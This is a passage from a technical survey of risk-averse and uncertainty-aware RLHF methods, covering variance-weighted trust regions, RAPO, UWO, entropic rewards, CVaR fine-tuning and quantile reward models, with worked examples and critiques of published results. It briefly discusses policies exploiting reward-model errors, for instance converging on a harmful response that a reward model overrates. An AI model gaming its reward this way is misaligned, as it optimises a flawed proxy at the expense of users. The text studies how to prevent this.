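where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below t. Investors who want the smallest chance of falling below a minimum return maximise the same kind of ratio, expected excess over standard deviation. The ratio is always positive here, because r*·v = vᵀHv, so the risk stays below 50% for every choice of H.

It remains to find the largest possible ratio. Let v* be the direction for H = Σ. It satisfies Σv* = r* − n*, where n* is again constant within each prompt. Any direction v that keeps the probabilities summing to one has n*·v = 0, so by Cauchy-Schwarz

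r*·v = v*ᵀΣv ≤ ‖v*‖_Σ · ‖v‖_Σ

Dividing by ‖v‖_Σ shows that the ratio never exceeds ‖v*‖_Σ. The covariance-weighted region reaches this maximum, so its risk is Φ(−‖v*‖_Σ). Another shape has the same risk only if its direction is a positive multiple of v*.

The radii of the two regions can be chosen separately. The 2024 and 2025 versions proved a narrower result, which tied the radii together and left out the requirement that probabilities sum to one, so their formulas for the best update did not in general describe a policy.

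Inside a covariance-weighted region, maximising the lower confidence bound R·d − κ‖d‖_Σ gives either the same update as minimising the degradation risk or no change at all, so the two criteria agree on the direction of any update. Staying at the reference is the safe choice under the lower bound, but it counts as a failure under the degradation risk, which requires a strict improvement.

### Dividing by the variance

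If the errors are independent, Σ is diagonal and the equation for d separates into one equation per response, R − n = βσ²d. The entries of d must sum to zero for each prompt, which fixes n at

c(x) = Σ_y [R(x, y)/σ²(x, y)] / Σ_y [1/σ²(x, y)]

This is the prompt's mean reward, with each response weighted by 1/σ². The best update is proportional to the score

S(x, y) = (R(x, y) − c(x)) / σ²(x, y)

Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 3 and error variances 9, 1 and 1, and the reference policy gives each response probability one third. For the unweighted region, v is proportional to (−1, 0, 1), so training fails when R₃ − R₁ ≤ 0. That difference has mean 2 and variance 10, so the risk is Φ(−0.63), or 26%. For the weighted region, the baseline computed from the true rewards is 2.42 and v* is (−0.16, −0.42, 0.58), so the risk is Φ(−0.86), or 20%.

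Now suppose the reward model overestimates response 1 by one standard deviation and scores the others correctly, so R = (4, 2, 3). The unweighted update moves probability from response 2 to response 1, in the direction (1, −1, 0). Moving 0.1 of probability lowers the expected true reward from 2 to 1.9. The weighted update moves in the direction (0.16, −0.58, 0.42). It also takes probability from response 2 but gives most of it to response 3, whose score is more reliable. Taking 0.1 from response 2 this way raises the expected true reward to about 2.05.

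Lowering the risk can also reduce the average gain. If both methods use step sizes with the same average KL divergence, the unweighted update in this example gains about 16% more true reward on average. The theorem concerns only minimising the chance of a loss, not how large the gains and losses are.

Dividing by the variance keeps the policy closer to the reference on responses whose scores are uncertain. Compared with a reliable response with the same score, an uncertain one gains less probability if the score is above c and loses less if it is below c. The method is therefore not quite pessimism in the sense of acting on a low estimate.

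### Subtracting the variance

The UWO rule multiplies the variance by a weight and subtracts the result from each score. Hahami and colleagues derive the weight 1/(2β) from a worst-case argument with Gaussian uncertainty. But subtraction can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the true rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the estimates are exactly right, but the variances are 9, 1 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, the scores become −1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and an unweighted update on them takes probability away from the best response. If it takes away 0.1, the expected true reward falls by 0.12. In this example, any weight above 0.25 turns a gain into a loss. Dividing by the variance cannot cause a loss when the estimates are exact, because the true gain is then proportional to the sum of (r* − c)²/σ², which is never negative.

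The comparison changes when the estimates contain errors. The table gives each rule's degradation risk for Gaussian errors with variances of 9, 1 and 1.

| Rule | True rewards 1, 2, 3 | True rewards 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 26% | 26% |
| Subtract 0.5 × variance | 3% | 74% |
| Divide by variance | 20% | 20% |

When the most uncertain response is also the worst, subtracting is much safer than dividing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares trust-region shapes for an unaltered, unbiased score. Subtracting changes the score and assumes that the reward model overrates uncertain responses. That assumption is often sensible, because much of the unfamiliar text that a policy produces during training is bad. If the reward model overrates each response by λσ² on average, subtracting λσ² corrects the bias exactly. Dividing has the more modest advantage that it does not depend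 on which responses are uncertain.

Biased errors hurt the dividing rule most when the biased score has low variance. In the original example, suppose the reward model overrates response 2 by 3 points on average, with the variance still 1. The weighted update's risk rises from 20% to 73%. The unweighted update's risk stays at 26%, because response 2 has exactly the average true reward and its score doesn't affect whether that update succeeds. If the bias is instead in the score of response 1, which is more uncertain, the risk is 38% with weighting and 62% without it. Weighting therefore protects against errors that come with high variance, but it can increase the risk when all the reward models make the same mistake, because their agreement keeps the variance low.

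### The flawed ratio formula

The 2024 and 2025 versions gave a different formula for dividing by the variance. They multiplied the log-ratio inside the KL divergence by each response's variance, which gives the objective E[R − βσ² · log(π/π_ref)], and stated that the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / (βσ²(x, y)))

They compared the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to measure return per unit of risk. The formula is not the optimum of that objective. The proof divides the whole objective by σ² inside the expectation, and since σ² differs between responses, this changes the problem. Solving the original problem gives

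π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − n(x)) / (βσ²(x, y)) − 1)

where n(x) is whatever baseline makes the probabilities sum to one. Such a baseline cancels in the ordinary KL solution, but here it changes each weight by a different factor, depending on σ², so it has to stay.

Leaving out the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 makes the policy depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale. With estimates of 1, 2 and 3, variances of 9, 1 and 1, a uniform reference and β = 1, the published formula gives the three responses probabilities of 4%, 26% and 70%. Subtracting 10 from every estimate should not change the policy, but the formula then gives 99.7% to response 1, which has the lowest estimate and the highest variance. The exact solution gives about 12%, 24% and 64% in both cases.

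Even the exact solution still lowers the uncertain response's probability from 33% to 14% when all three estimates are equal. For small changes, the variance-weighted log-ratio contains the term σ²·d, which has the same effect as subtracting βσ² from each reward. The penalty in the earlier versions therefore subtracted the variance as well as dividing by it. The score (R − c)/σ² avoids both problems because it does not change when every reward shifts by a constant, and it is zero when all the estimates are equal.

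### Policies computed by a neural network

A language model cannot change each response's probability separately, because training adjusts parameters θ that all the responses share. For a small parameter change δθ, the policy changes by about J·δθ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the parameters. Banerjee and colleagues extend the theorem to trust regions of the form ½ δθᵀM δθ ≤ ε. The half-space argument carries over with v = JM⁻¹Jᵀr*, and the same ratio determines the risk. Among the directions that the parameters can produce, the best comes from

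M = JᵀΣJ

which measures a parameter change by the reward uncertainty of the policy change it causes. The resulting direction is the closest reachable one to v*, in the geometry defined by Σ. The proof assumes that no two parameter changes have the same effect on the policy, which large networks probably violate.

In a small simulation with eight responses, the unrestricted optimum had a 0.8% risk of a worse policy, as did parameters that could reach all seven independent directions. With only two directions available, the risk was 15.0% for JᵀΣJ, 15.8% for the Fisher matrix (the KL-based choice) and 17.7% for the identity. The limited choice of directions therefore affected the risk far more than the shape of the trust region did. For a model with 7 billion parameters, JᵀΣJ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute or store.

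### From the theorem to RAPO

The practical algorithm, RAPO, changes the reward but not the trust region. In theory this loses nothing, because an unweighted region with S as the reward gives an update proportional to S, as the covariance-weighted region does with R. A KL region gives the same update if the reward is S divided by the reference probability, because the division cancels the KL region's own weighting.

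Neither version works for long texts. The unweighted constraint multiplies each sampled term by the probability of an entire response, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero for texts of even a hundred tokens. The KL version divides by the same tiny numbers. Banerjee and colleagues compared sixteen responses per prompt and found that the reference log-probabilities typically spanned 56 nats, so the divisors for a single prompt differed by a factor of about 10²⁴, and the least likely response in a batch would determine the update.

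RAPO therefore runs PPO on S with the usual KL penalty. A small step then changes each response's probability in proportion to both its score and its reference probability, and this direction is optimal only if the reference is uniform. The small-step condition also fails for language models, because it requires the radius ε to be smaller than the square of the least likely response's probability. For whole texts, such a radius is too small for any commonly used number format to represent.

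If the baseline c were computed separately for each prompt, every score would usually be zero, because PPO usually draws one response per prompt and the weighted mean of one reward is that reward. RAPO instead uses a single baseline for the whole batch of prompts, which brings back part of the flaw in the ratio formula. Suppose one prompt's responses have estimates of 1, 2 and 3, variances of 9, 1 and 1, and a batch baseline of 5. The scores are −0.44, −3 and −2, so the response with the lowest estimate and the highest variance gets the highest score. For prompts whose rewards lie above the baseline, the error favours reliable responses.

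Sampling several responses per prompt would solve this but take more compute. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) already samples in groups, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO and gives uncertain rewards less weight within each group.

### Experiments before the 2026 theorem

In 2024, the researchers tested the variance-weighted log-ratio on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, though they weighted the log-ratio by σ rather than σ². The model continued the openings of film reviews with at most ten tokens, and ten reward models on a shared base scored the continuations. The researchers trained 40 policies with standard PPO and 40 with the weighted penalty, adjusting β so that both groups ended at a similar KL divergence. They then used a larger reward model to evaluate the results. The average reward from this model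 was 0.19 for the reference policy, 0.34 for standard PPO and 0.22 for the weighted penalty. The variance across policies was 0.06 for standard PPO and 0.012 for the weighted penalty.

The cautious policies' lower spread did not necessarily mean a lower risk of degradation. If the policies' average rewards are roughly Gaussian, these figures imply that about 27% of the standard policies and 39% of the cautious ones fell below the reference's average. The cautious policies' mean was hardly above it. A repeat with 100 policies per method was more favourable to the cautious method. The means were 0.15 for the reference, 0.43 for standard PPO and 0.41 for the cautious method, and the implied risks were about 8% for standard PPO and 2% for the cautious method.

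The 2025 experiments used 80 policies per method and added two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B. For these, the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 to estimate how a diverse population would rate a text's aesthetic value, as an interval between 1 and 100. Training drew a reward at random from the interval. Across the seven combinations of policy and reward model, the two methods had statistically indistinguishable mean rewards, while the variance across policies was 2.5 to 9 times higher for standard PPO. The degradation risk fell in every combination, though by very different amounts:

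| Policy | Source of rewards | Standard PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten-model ensemble | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

For Mistral and Qwen, the true reward was the midpoint of the same interval, so the errors were unbiased and had known variance by construction. The algorithm also drew a new error each time it scored a response, whereas a real reward model makes the same mistake every time, which training can exploit. The width of the interval represented disagreement among readers, which more data would not remove.

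The GPT-2 runs used a separate judge for the true reward, but every run trained on the average of the same ten reward models. The 80 policies therefore shared one set of reward errors and differed because of randomness in training. The theorem's probability is over the reward errors rather than the randomness in training.

A further test supports the theory that the benefit comes from differences in variance between responses. When the researchers narrowed the permitted ratings for Qwen from 1–100 to 1–10, the responses' variances became more alike. Standard PPO's variance across policies was then 1.8 times the cautious method's, down from 4.5 times.

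### Simulations and the sixteen-candidate test

The 2026 version begins with simulated bandits, each representing one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Banerjee and colleagues drew error variances at random, with the largest up to 50 times the smallest, then drew thousands of noisy reward estimates and solved exactly for the best small update. With 50 to 1,000 responses and a uniform reference, the covariance-weighted region had a degradation risk of 5% to 7%, compared with 16% to 19% for the unweighted one.

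Subtracting 0.1 times the variance gave about the same risk as the unweighted region, and subtracting the full variance roughly doubled that risk. These simulations drew the variances independently of the true rewards, so they left out the case where subtraction helps most.

A second set of simulations varied how unequal the variances were and how well the method knew them.

| Ratio of largest to smallest variance | Source of the variances | Unweighted risk | Weighted risk |
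|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | Exact | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 50 | Exact | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 200 | Exact | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| 50 | Ten reward models | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 50 | Five reward models | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 50 | Three reward models | 3.4% | 5.2% |

With three reward models, the estimated variances were so noisy that weighting by them was worse than ignoring uncertainty.

Two more simulations are relevant to RAPO, which relies on a KL penalty and takes steps far larger than the theorem allows. When the reference policy strongly favoured a few responses, the KL-shaped region had a risk of 41%, compared with 19% for the unweighted region. Weighting the KL-shaped region by the variance reduced its risk only to 37%. When the steps were too large, the optimal update pushed some probabilities to zero and the closed form no longer held. It predicted a risk of 3.5%, but the simulation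 measured 9.9%. At 200 times the permitted radius, the covariance-weighted region was the riskier of the two in one of twenty problems.

The next test replaced simulated rewards with real reward models but kept the problem small enough to solve exactly. Qwen2.5-0.5B generated sixteen responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with human preference labels. Twenty reward models with a shared base scored the responses. Each reward model supplied R once, with the other nineteen supplying the variance, so an error in R could not affect the correction applied to it. A separate reward model from AlpacaFarm served as the true, or gold, reward. Pairing each prompt with each choice of R gave 10,240 problems, and every solution met the small-step condition.

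The variances differed little between the candidates for a prompt, so the weighting has little effect. Harmless offsets between reward models may partly explain this, because the practical score uses only the individual variances and so does not remove the offsets. If the offsets have a variance of 16, for example, error variances of 9 and 1 become 25 and 17, and their ratio falls from 9 to about 1.5.

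### PPO on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B

Finally, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B for 3,000 PPO steps per run. Each run used one of the twenty reward models as its reward, so the policies differed in their reward errors, as the theorem requires. Every 250 steps, the gold model scored the policy's answers to 128 held-out prompts. For each of several limits on KL divergence, they took the last checkpoint within the limit and recorded whether its mean gold reward was above the reference's.

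The table gives the degradation risk for Qwen2.5-7B, as a range over KL limits from 0.5 to 8.

| Reward models | Standard PPO | UWO, λ = 0.1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.64 | 0.27–0.62 | 0.05–0.07 |
| 10 | 0.43–0.72 | 0.42–0.71 | 0.10–0.17 |
| 5 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.14–0.22 |

RAPO's advantage is large at every KL limit, but the theorem does not explain it. In the theory, risk does not depend on the distance from the reference and can never reach 50%, but with twenty reward models, standard PPO's risk rose steadily with the KL limit and reached 64%. The reward errors were biased or the steps were too large for the theory, and probably both. The sixteen-candidate test also suggests that the variances within a prompt differ too little for weighting to reduce risk this much. Because RAPO uses a single baseline per batch, it also gives less weight to whole prompts with uncertain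 rewards, which might account for some of RAPO's advantage.

The protocol does not ensure that the methods moved equally far from the reference policy. A policy that stops at a KL divergence of 1 still counts as a result for the limit of 8, and standard PPO was safer at smaller distances. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would show whether RAPO finds better directions or just stays closer to the reference.

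The reward models were weak. On held-out pairs they matched the human label 58.6% of the time on average, and their average loss was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Better reward models would probably leave less risk to remove. The UWO comparison used only λ = 0.1, which changed the results very little, so it gives almost no evidence about stronger subtraction.

Banerjee and colleagues report how often policies failed to beat the reference but not the policies' mean gold reward. A method that improves slightly on the reference every time would have a risk of zero, so readers cannot tell from these figures how much average improvement RAPO gives up, if any.

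The number of runs behind the Qwen results is also unclear. The protocol description gives 18 to 20 runs per KL limit, while an accompanying table gives 60 to 69. Neither range fits RAPO's reported risk of 0.070 at the smallest limit. With 60 runs, four failures would give 0.067 and five would give 0.083. All the reported Qwen risks could be failure counts divided by 600.

The effect of ensemble size is puzzling too. RAPO's risk rises as the number of reward models falls from twenty to five, which would be expected if the variance estimates get worse. But standard PPO doesn't use the variance, and its risk at the smallest KL limit also rises, from 0.28 to 0.48. Averaging the reward over the ensemble could explain this, since a smaller ensemble gives a noisier average, but the protocol specifies a single reward model per run. Something besides the quality of the variance estimates must have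 changed between the rows, so we can't attribute the rise in RAPO's risk to those estimates alone.

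## What do risk-averse objectives look like in language-model fine-tuning?

A risk-averse objective replaces an average with a measure that gives more weight to bad cases. For degradation risk, the bad case is a policy whose average true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. But a policy with a high average can still give one user in a thousand dangerous advice, or get that average from responses that only some reward models rate highly. Researchers use the same few formulas for all of these problems, and what a formula protects against depends on which quantity varies, such as the response or the reward model.

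| What varies | What the objective scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model, for one response | That response's reward | Ensemble rules, entropic reward |
| The reward model, for a whole policy | The policy's average reward | Lower confidence bound, degradation risk |
| The prompt, response or reader | The reward of one interaction | CVaR fine-tuning, quantile reward models |

### Four ways to weigh bad cases

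Let Z be a random reward with mean μ and variance σ². Hahami and colleagues illustrate their theory with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect response highly while two flag it. Suppose the eight score it 2 and the two score it −2. The table shows the value of each objective for these scores, and again with the two low scores lowered to −20. Each variance is the sum of squared deviations from the mean divided by K − 1, where K is the number of models.

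| Objective | Definition | Low scores of −2 | Low scores of −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.5 | μ − λσ² | −0.22 | −45.4 |
| Quantile, α = 25% | The value that Z falls below with probability α | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR, α = 25% | The average of Z over the worst fraction α of cases | −1.2 | −15.6 |
| Entropic, τ = 1 | −τ log E[exp(−Z/τ)] | −0.46 | −18.4 |

A quantile protects only against bad cases that are common enough. The 25% quantile stays the same however low the two low scores are, because they make up only 20% of the ensemble. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does depend on how low they are. At the same level, it averages the two low scores and one high score, with the high score given half the weight of each low one. CVaR is also the lowest average that can be obtained by reweighting the cases so that no case's probability is multiplied by more than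 1/α.

The mean-variance objective penalises spread above the mean as well as below it, so it can rank one response over another that every reward model scores at least as high. Suppose every reward model gives response A a score of 1, while half of them give response B a 1 and the other half give it a 5. B's mean is 3, but its variance is at least 4, so with λ = 1 its penalised score is at most −1 and A ranks higher. None of the other objectives in the table can produce this error.

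The entropic objective weights each case by a factor that grows exponentially as the reward falls. The parameter τ sets how quickly this factor grows, and when τ is small, the result depends almost entirely on the lowest reward.

### The entropic reward as a worst case

Hahami and colleagues derive the entropic reward by imagining an opponent. The reward r of one response has a distribution p, which an ensemble might supply. The opponent replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward low, but pays a cost for moving away from p:

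minimise over Q:  E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p)

The solution uses the same rearrangement as the KL-penalised policy problem. Let C = E_p[exp(−r/τ)] and Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/τ) / C. Substituting Q* into the definition of KL divergence gives

E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) = τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ log C

The last term does not depend on Q, and the KL term before it reaches its minimum of zero when Q equals Q*. The worst-case reward is therefore −τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)]. Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β, the coefficient of the policy's own KL penalty, which gives

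−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The three ensemble rules are special cases. When τ is very large, the opponent cannot afford to change anything, and the result is the mean. When τ approaches zero, changes are free, so the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score and the result is the worst-case rule. If r is Gaussian, E[exp(−r/τ)] equals exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), and the reward is exactly

μ − σ²/(2τ)

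This is the variance penalty (UWO) with λ = 1/(2τ), or 1/(2β) when the two coefficients are equal. It also removes the problem that λ depends on the scale of the scores, provided τ scales with them.

For other distributions, the variance penalty is an approximation. The table compares it with the exact entropic reward for the ensemble with eight scores of 2 and two of −2.

| τ | Exact entropic reward | Gaussian formula |
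|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.02 |

At τ = 1, the Gaussian formula gives too high a value because it ignores the skew towards low scores. At τ = 0.25, its value of −4.49 is far too low. It is below every model's score, so no reweighting of the ten models could produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. The recommendation is reasonable for moderate τ, but for small τ the exact formula has the advantage of never falling below the lowest score.

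Setting τ equal to β is a choice, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge, and the derivation does not require it. The coefficient β controls how far the policy moves from the reference, while τ controls how much to distrust the reward models. If the two are tied, a developer who relaxes the KL penalty also makes the reward more pessimistic. That may be sensible, since a policy that moves further depends more on uncertain scores, but it can make the reward extremely pessimistic. With K equally weighted models, the entropic reward exceeds the lowest score by at most τ log K, which is 0.23 for ten models and τ = 0.1. The tied version is then almost the worst-case rule unless the scores differ very little. By comparison, the weight λ = 0.1 that Banerjee and colleagues tested corresponds to τ = 5.

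When τ = β, the entropic rule multiplies a response's reference probability by the harmonic mean of the ten models' factors exp(R/β), whereas the mean rule uses their geometric mean. In the example with β = 1, the harmonic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 3.3.

Uncertainty alone does not imply pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also consider a Bayesian calculation with no opponent, which treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. This uses the arithmetic mean of the factors, 5.9 in the example, and gives the reward +β log E[exp(r/β)]. For Gaussian uncertainty, it adds σ²/(2β) to the mean reward, whereas the version with an opponent subtracts it. The pessimism therefore comes from assuming an opponent, which is an assumption about how training exploits errors.

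### Worst cases per response and per policy

The ensemble rules lower each response's reward before the rewards are averaged over the policy's responses. A developer could instead compute the policy's average reward under each reward model and then take the lowest average, which can give a different result.

Suppose one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and a second model scores them 0 and 1. Each response has a minimum score of 0, so a policy that gives each half the time receives 0 when the minimum is taken per response. The same policy averages 0.5 under both models, so it receives 0.5 when the minimum is taken over the policy's average reward. The per-response value is never higher, because the lowest-scoring model can differ from one response to the next. The same ordering holds for CVaR and the entropic objective.

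The harsher rule, the per-response minimum, can change which policy is chosen. If both models score a third response 0.3, this rule favours always giving that response, even though mixing the first two equally would earn 0.5 whichever model is right.

The gap between penalising each response and penalising the policy's average reward grows with the number of prompts. If a policy answers 100 prompts and the reward errors are independent with standard deviation 1, subtracting two standard errors from each reward lowers the average by 2. The average has a standard error of 0.1, so a two-standard-error penalty on the average is only 0.2. Penalising each response is easier to defend when the errors do not cancel. This can happen because a reward model may make the same mistake on many prompts, and because training selects responses whose rewards are overestimated.

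For Gaussian errors, the entropic value of a policy change d is

R·d − dᵀΣd/(2τ)

The penalty is the quantity that a covariance-weighted trust region limits.

Per-response rules remain popular partly because they are easy to use. Each response gets one adjusted score, and PPO runs as usual. With a policy-level rule, the worst reward model can change whenever the policy does, so the algorithm has to keep recomputing it, as the adversarial method AdvPO does. The algorithm should also compare gains over the reference policy, so that harmless offsets between the reward models do not determine which one is worst.

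### CVaR fine-tuning

The remaining methods usually start from one reward model and try to prevent bad outcomes as that model measures them. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used CVaR to reduce toxic and negative text. Their algorithm, RA-RLHF, aims to maximise

E[R | R ≤ q_α]

where q_α is the α-quantile of the policy's rewards. In each iteration the policy answers a batch of prompts, and PPO updates it using only the answers with the lowest rewards. Training begins with the whole batch, because a policy that learns only from its failures sees no examples of success. The share then falls at a constant rate until it reaches α.

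In one task, GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews positively. For the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. Scores varied considerably across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF. Models trained with RA-RLHF also wrote less toxic continuations in two other tasks. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the sentiment score was −1.51 with RLHF and −1.11 with RA-RLHF, though in a single run.

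The gains came with slightly worse language modelling. GPT-2's perplexity on positive reviews, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 44.3 after RLHF and 47.4 after RA-RLHF. A continuation can also score higher on sentiment without being better. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and ended with "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued "was fantastic and I loved" and scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the RLHF model's continuation.

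RA-RLHF ranks answers by reward across the whole batch, so the low-reward tail tends to consist of answers to hostile prompts. Suppose a friendly prompt yields rewards of 3 or 1 and a hostile one yields −1 or −3, all equally often. With α = 50%, the pooled tail contains only answers to the hostile prompt, and their average reward is −2. Computing CVaR separately for each prompt would include the friendly prompt's worse answer, and the average of 1 and −3 would be −1.

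Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the per-prompt version. They rely on a second formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over t:  t − E[max(t − Z, 0)]/α

The right-hand side changes with t at a rate of 1 − P(Z < t)/α. This rate is zero when a fraction α of outcomes lies below t, so the best t is the α-quantile. A small network learns t while the policy trains on the rest of the expression, which avoids sorting answers and discarding most of them.

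The main addition is a single policy that can use many values of α, so a user can choose the degree of caution without retraining. During training, α is drawn at random, and another small network converts it into weights for combining five sets of attention parameters. This adds about 1% to the parameter count.

The main experiments trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at α = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. On a harmlessness task, the average score for the worst 20% of answers was −2.83 before training. After training, it was 8.54 for the adjustable policy, 8.58 for an RA-RLHF policy trained specifically for 20%, and 5.57 for one trained for 90%. A separate language model acting as judge chose the specifically trained policies 52% to 56% of the time at the four intermediate levels. Liu and colleagues report comparable performance for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

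Training for the worst answers did little to reduce broader performance on this task. The RA-RLHF policy trained for the worst 10% scored 9.14 on the worst 80% of answers, compared with 8.74 for the policy trained for the worst 90%. On film reviews the order reversed, with scores of 0.79 and 0.89, but that difference was smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about 0.25.

### Why CVaR does not correct a wrong reward model

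A language model's text contains exactly the tokens it samples, so for a given prompt the only randomness is the policy's own sampling. This limits what CVaR can change, compared with a robot task where a slippery floor can make the outcome random whatever the policy does.

Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward after the KL penalty,

G = R − β · log(π/π_ref)

The ordinary optimum is π_R = π_ref · exp(R/β)/Z, so the log-ratio is R/β − log Z and G = β log Z for every response. For example, suppose two responses score 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 1. The optimum then gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and G = 0.62 for both.

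At the ordinary optimum, G is the constant β log Z, so its CVaR is β log Z at every α. No other policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and the mean of G never exceeds β log Z. So if the policy can represent any distribution, the exact optimum is the ordinary one for every α. The same holds when prompts are pooled, by Jensen's inequality applied to the threshold formula. The differences in the experiments must therefore come from training that stops short of the optimum or from parameters shared by many responses. Concentrating on low-reward answers can improve how a limited model uses its training, but the target remains just as exposed to reward errors.

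Putting the KL penalty outside CVaR does change the optimum. Maximising CVaR_α(R) − β·KL gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−max(t − R(x, y), 0)/(αβ))

with t chosen to maximise the objective. All responses scoring above t now keep their original odds against one another, so the policy gains nothing by chasing the very highest scores. This removes one cause of overoptimisation. But a harmful response with a score mistakenly above t still escapes the penalty.

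Suppose a reward model gives a harmful response a 3 and every other response at most a 2. A policy that always gives the harmful response has a CVaR of 3 at every α, so maximising CVaR favours that policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still exploit errors in a learned reward. To protect against this, a developer would need a reward that is lower where its estimate is uncertain, and could then apply CVaR to that reward.

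### Quantile reward models

A response can also have different outcomes for different readers. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a reward model to predict a distribution of ratings. The model estimates 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. Quantile regression fits each quantile with an asymmetric loss. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalises predicting too high nine times as much per point as predicting too low, so the best prediction has 10% of the ratings below it. A second network then weights the attributes according to the prompt.

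The training reward is the average of −exp(−a·r) over all the quantile estimates, not a low quantile, and a sets the aversion to low ratings. It ranks responses exactly as the entropic reward with τ = 1/a does. But it omits the entropic reward's logarithm, so improving a good response raises the training reward much less than improving a bad one.

Dorka built the distributional reward model on Llama-3 8B. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models choose the better of two responses, while a similar model that doesn't predict distributions scored 90.8. After reinforcement learning, the risk-averse policy had higher estimated rewards at the 5% to 25% quantiles than a policy trained on the mean, and a similar mean reward. The reward model used in training also produced these estimates, so they show that the policy learned its objective, but not that readers would find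 fewer of its answers terrible.

The distribution describes variation in ratings, which is aleatoric uncertainty. It does not widen merely because a response is unlike the training data. It can also hide conflicts between attributes, because Dorka averages their quantiles. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, averaging them with equal weights gives a certain score of 0.5, with no sign of risk.

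### Rewards learned from few comparisons

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, use CVaR to guard against the uncertainty that comes from scarce data. Their method, UA-PbRL, uses a Beta distribution to estimate the probability that a response would beat an average one. The distribution's two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. Three wins and one loss give a mean of 75% with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, while 75 wins and 25 losses give the same mean with a standard deviation of only 4 points. The method uses this distribution as a prior when it learns rewards, then trains a policy to maximise the CVaR of its total reward.

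In a simulated walking task, the method's average reward in the worst 10% of episodes was −2,215, compared with −3,092 for ordinary preference-based learning. Its overall mean was slightly worse, at −1,896 compared with −1,815. Both the Beta prior and CVaR helped, since replacing the prior with a uniform one lowered the worst-case result to −2,577, and replacing CVaR with the mean lowered it to −2,635. However, the task's design favours the method. Xu and colleagues added noise to movements in a dangerous region, which made paths there more varied and comparisons of any one path rarer, so scarce data indicated danger.

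They also fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B on safety preferences and used GPT-4o to judge answers to 280 test prompts. They report that the method reduced harmful answers and attribute this to harmful text being rare in the data. But CVaR would also discourage good answers that are rare.

The published training loss also seems to work against the method's purpose. The reward model draws a sample, an iterative rule refines it using the comparisons and the prior, and training minimises the squared difference between the original and refined samples. Xu and colleagues prove that the refinement reaches the same value from any starting point, so if it runs to completion, the loss is smallest when the samples have no spread. Any remaining spread must then come from incomplete refinement, unfinished training or random dropout in the network, which makes it an indirect measure of how many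 comparisons exist.

The similarly named *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) treats reward uncertainty in the opposite way. It assumes that the algorithm can request new comparisons. Its objective is averse to bad outcomes, but among policies that could still be optimal, the algorithm chooses the pair whose values might differ most, because comparing them should be informative.

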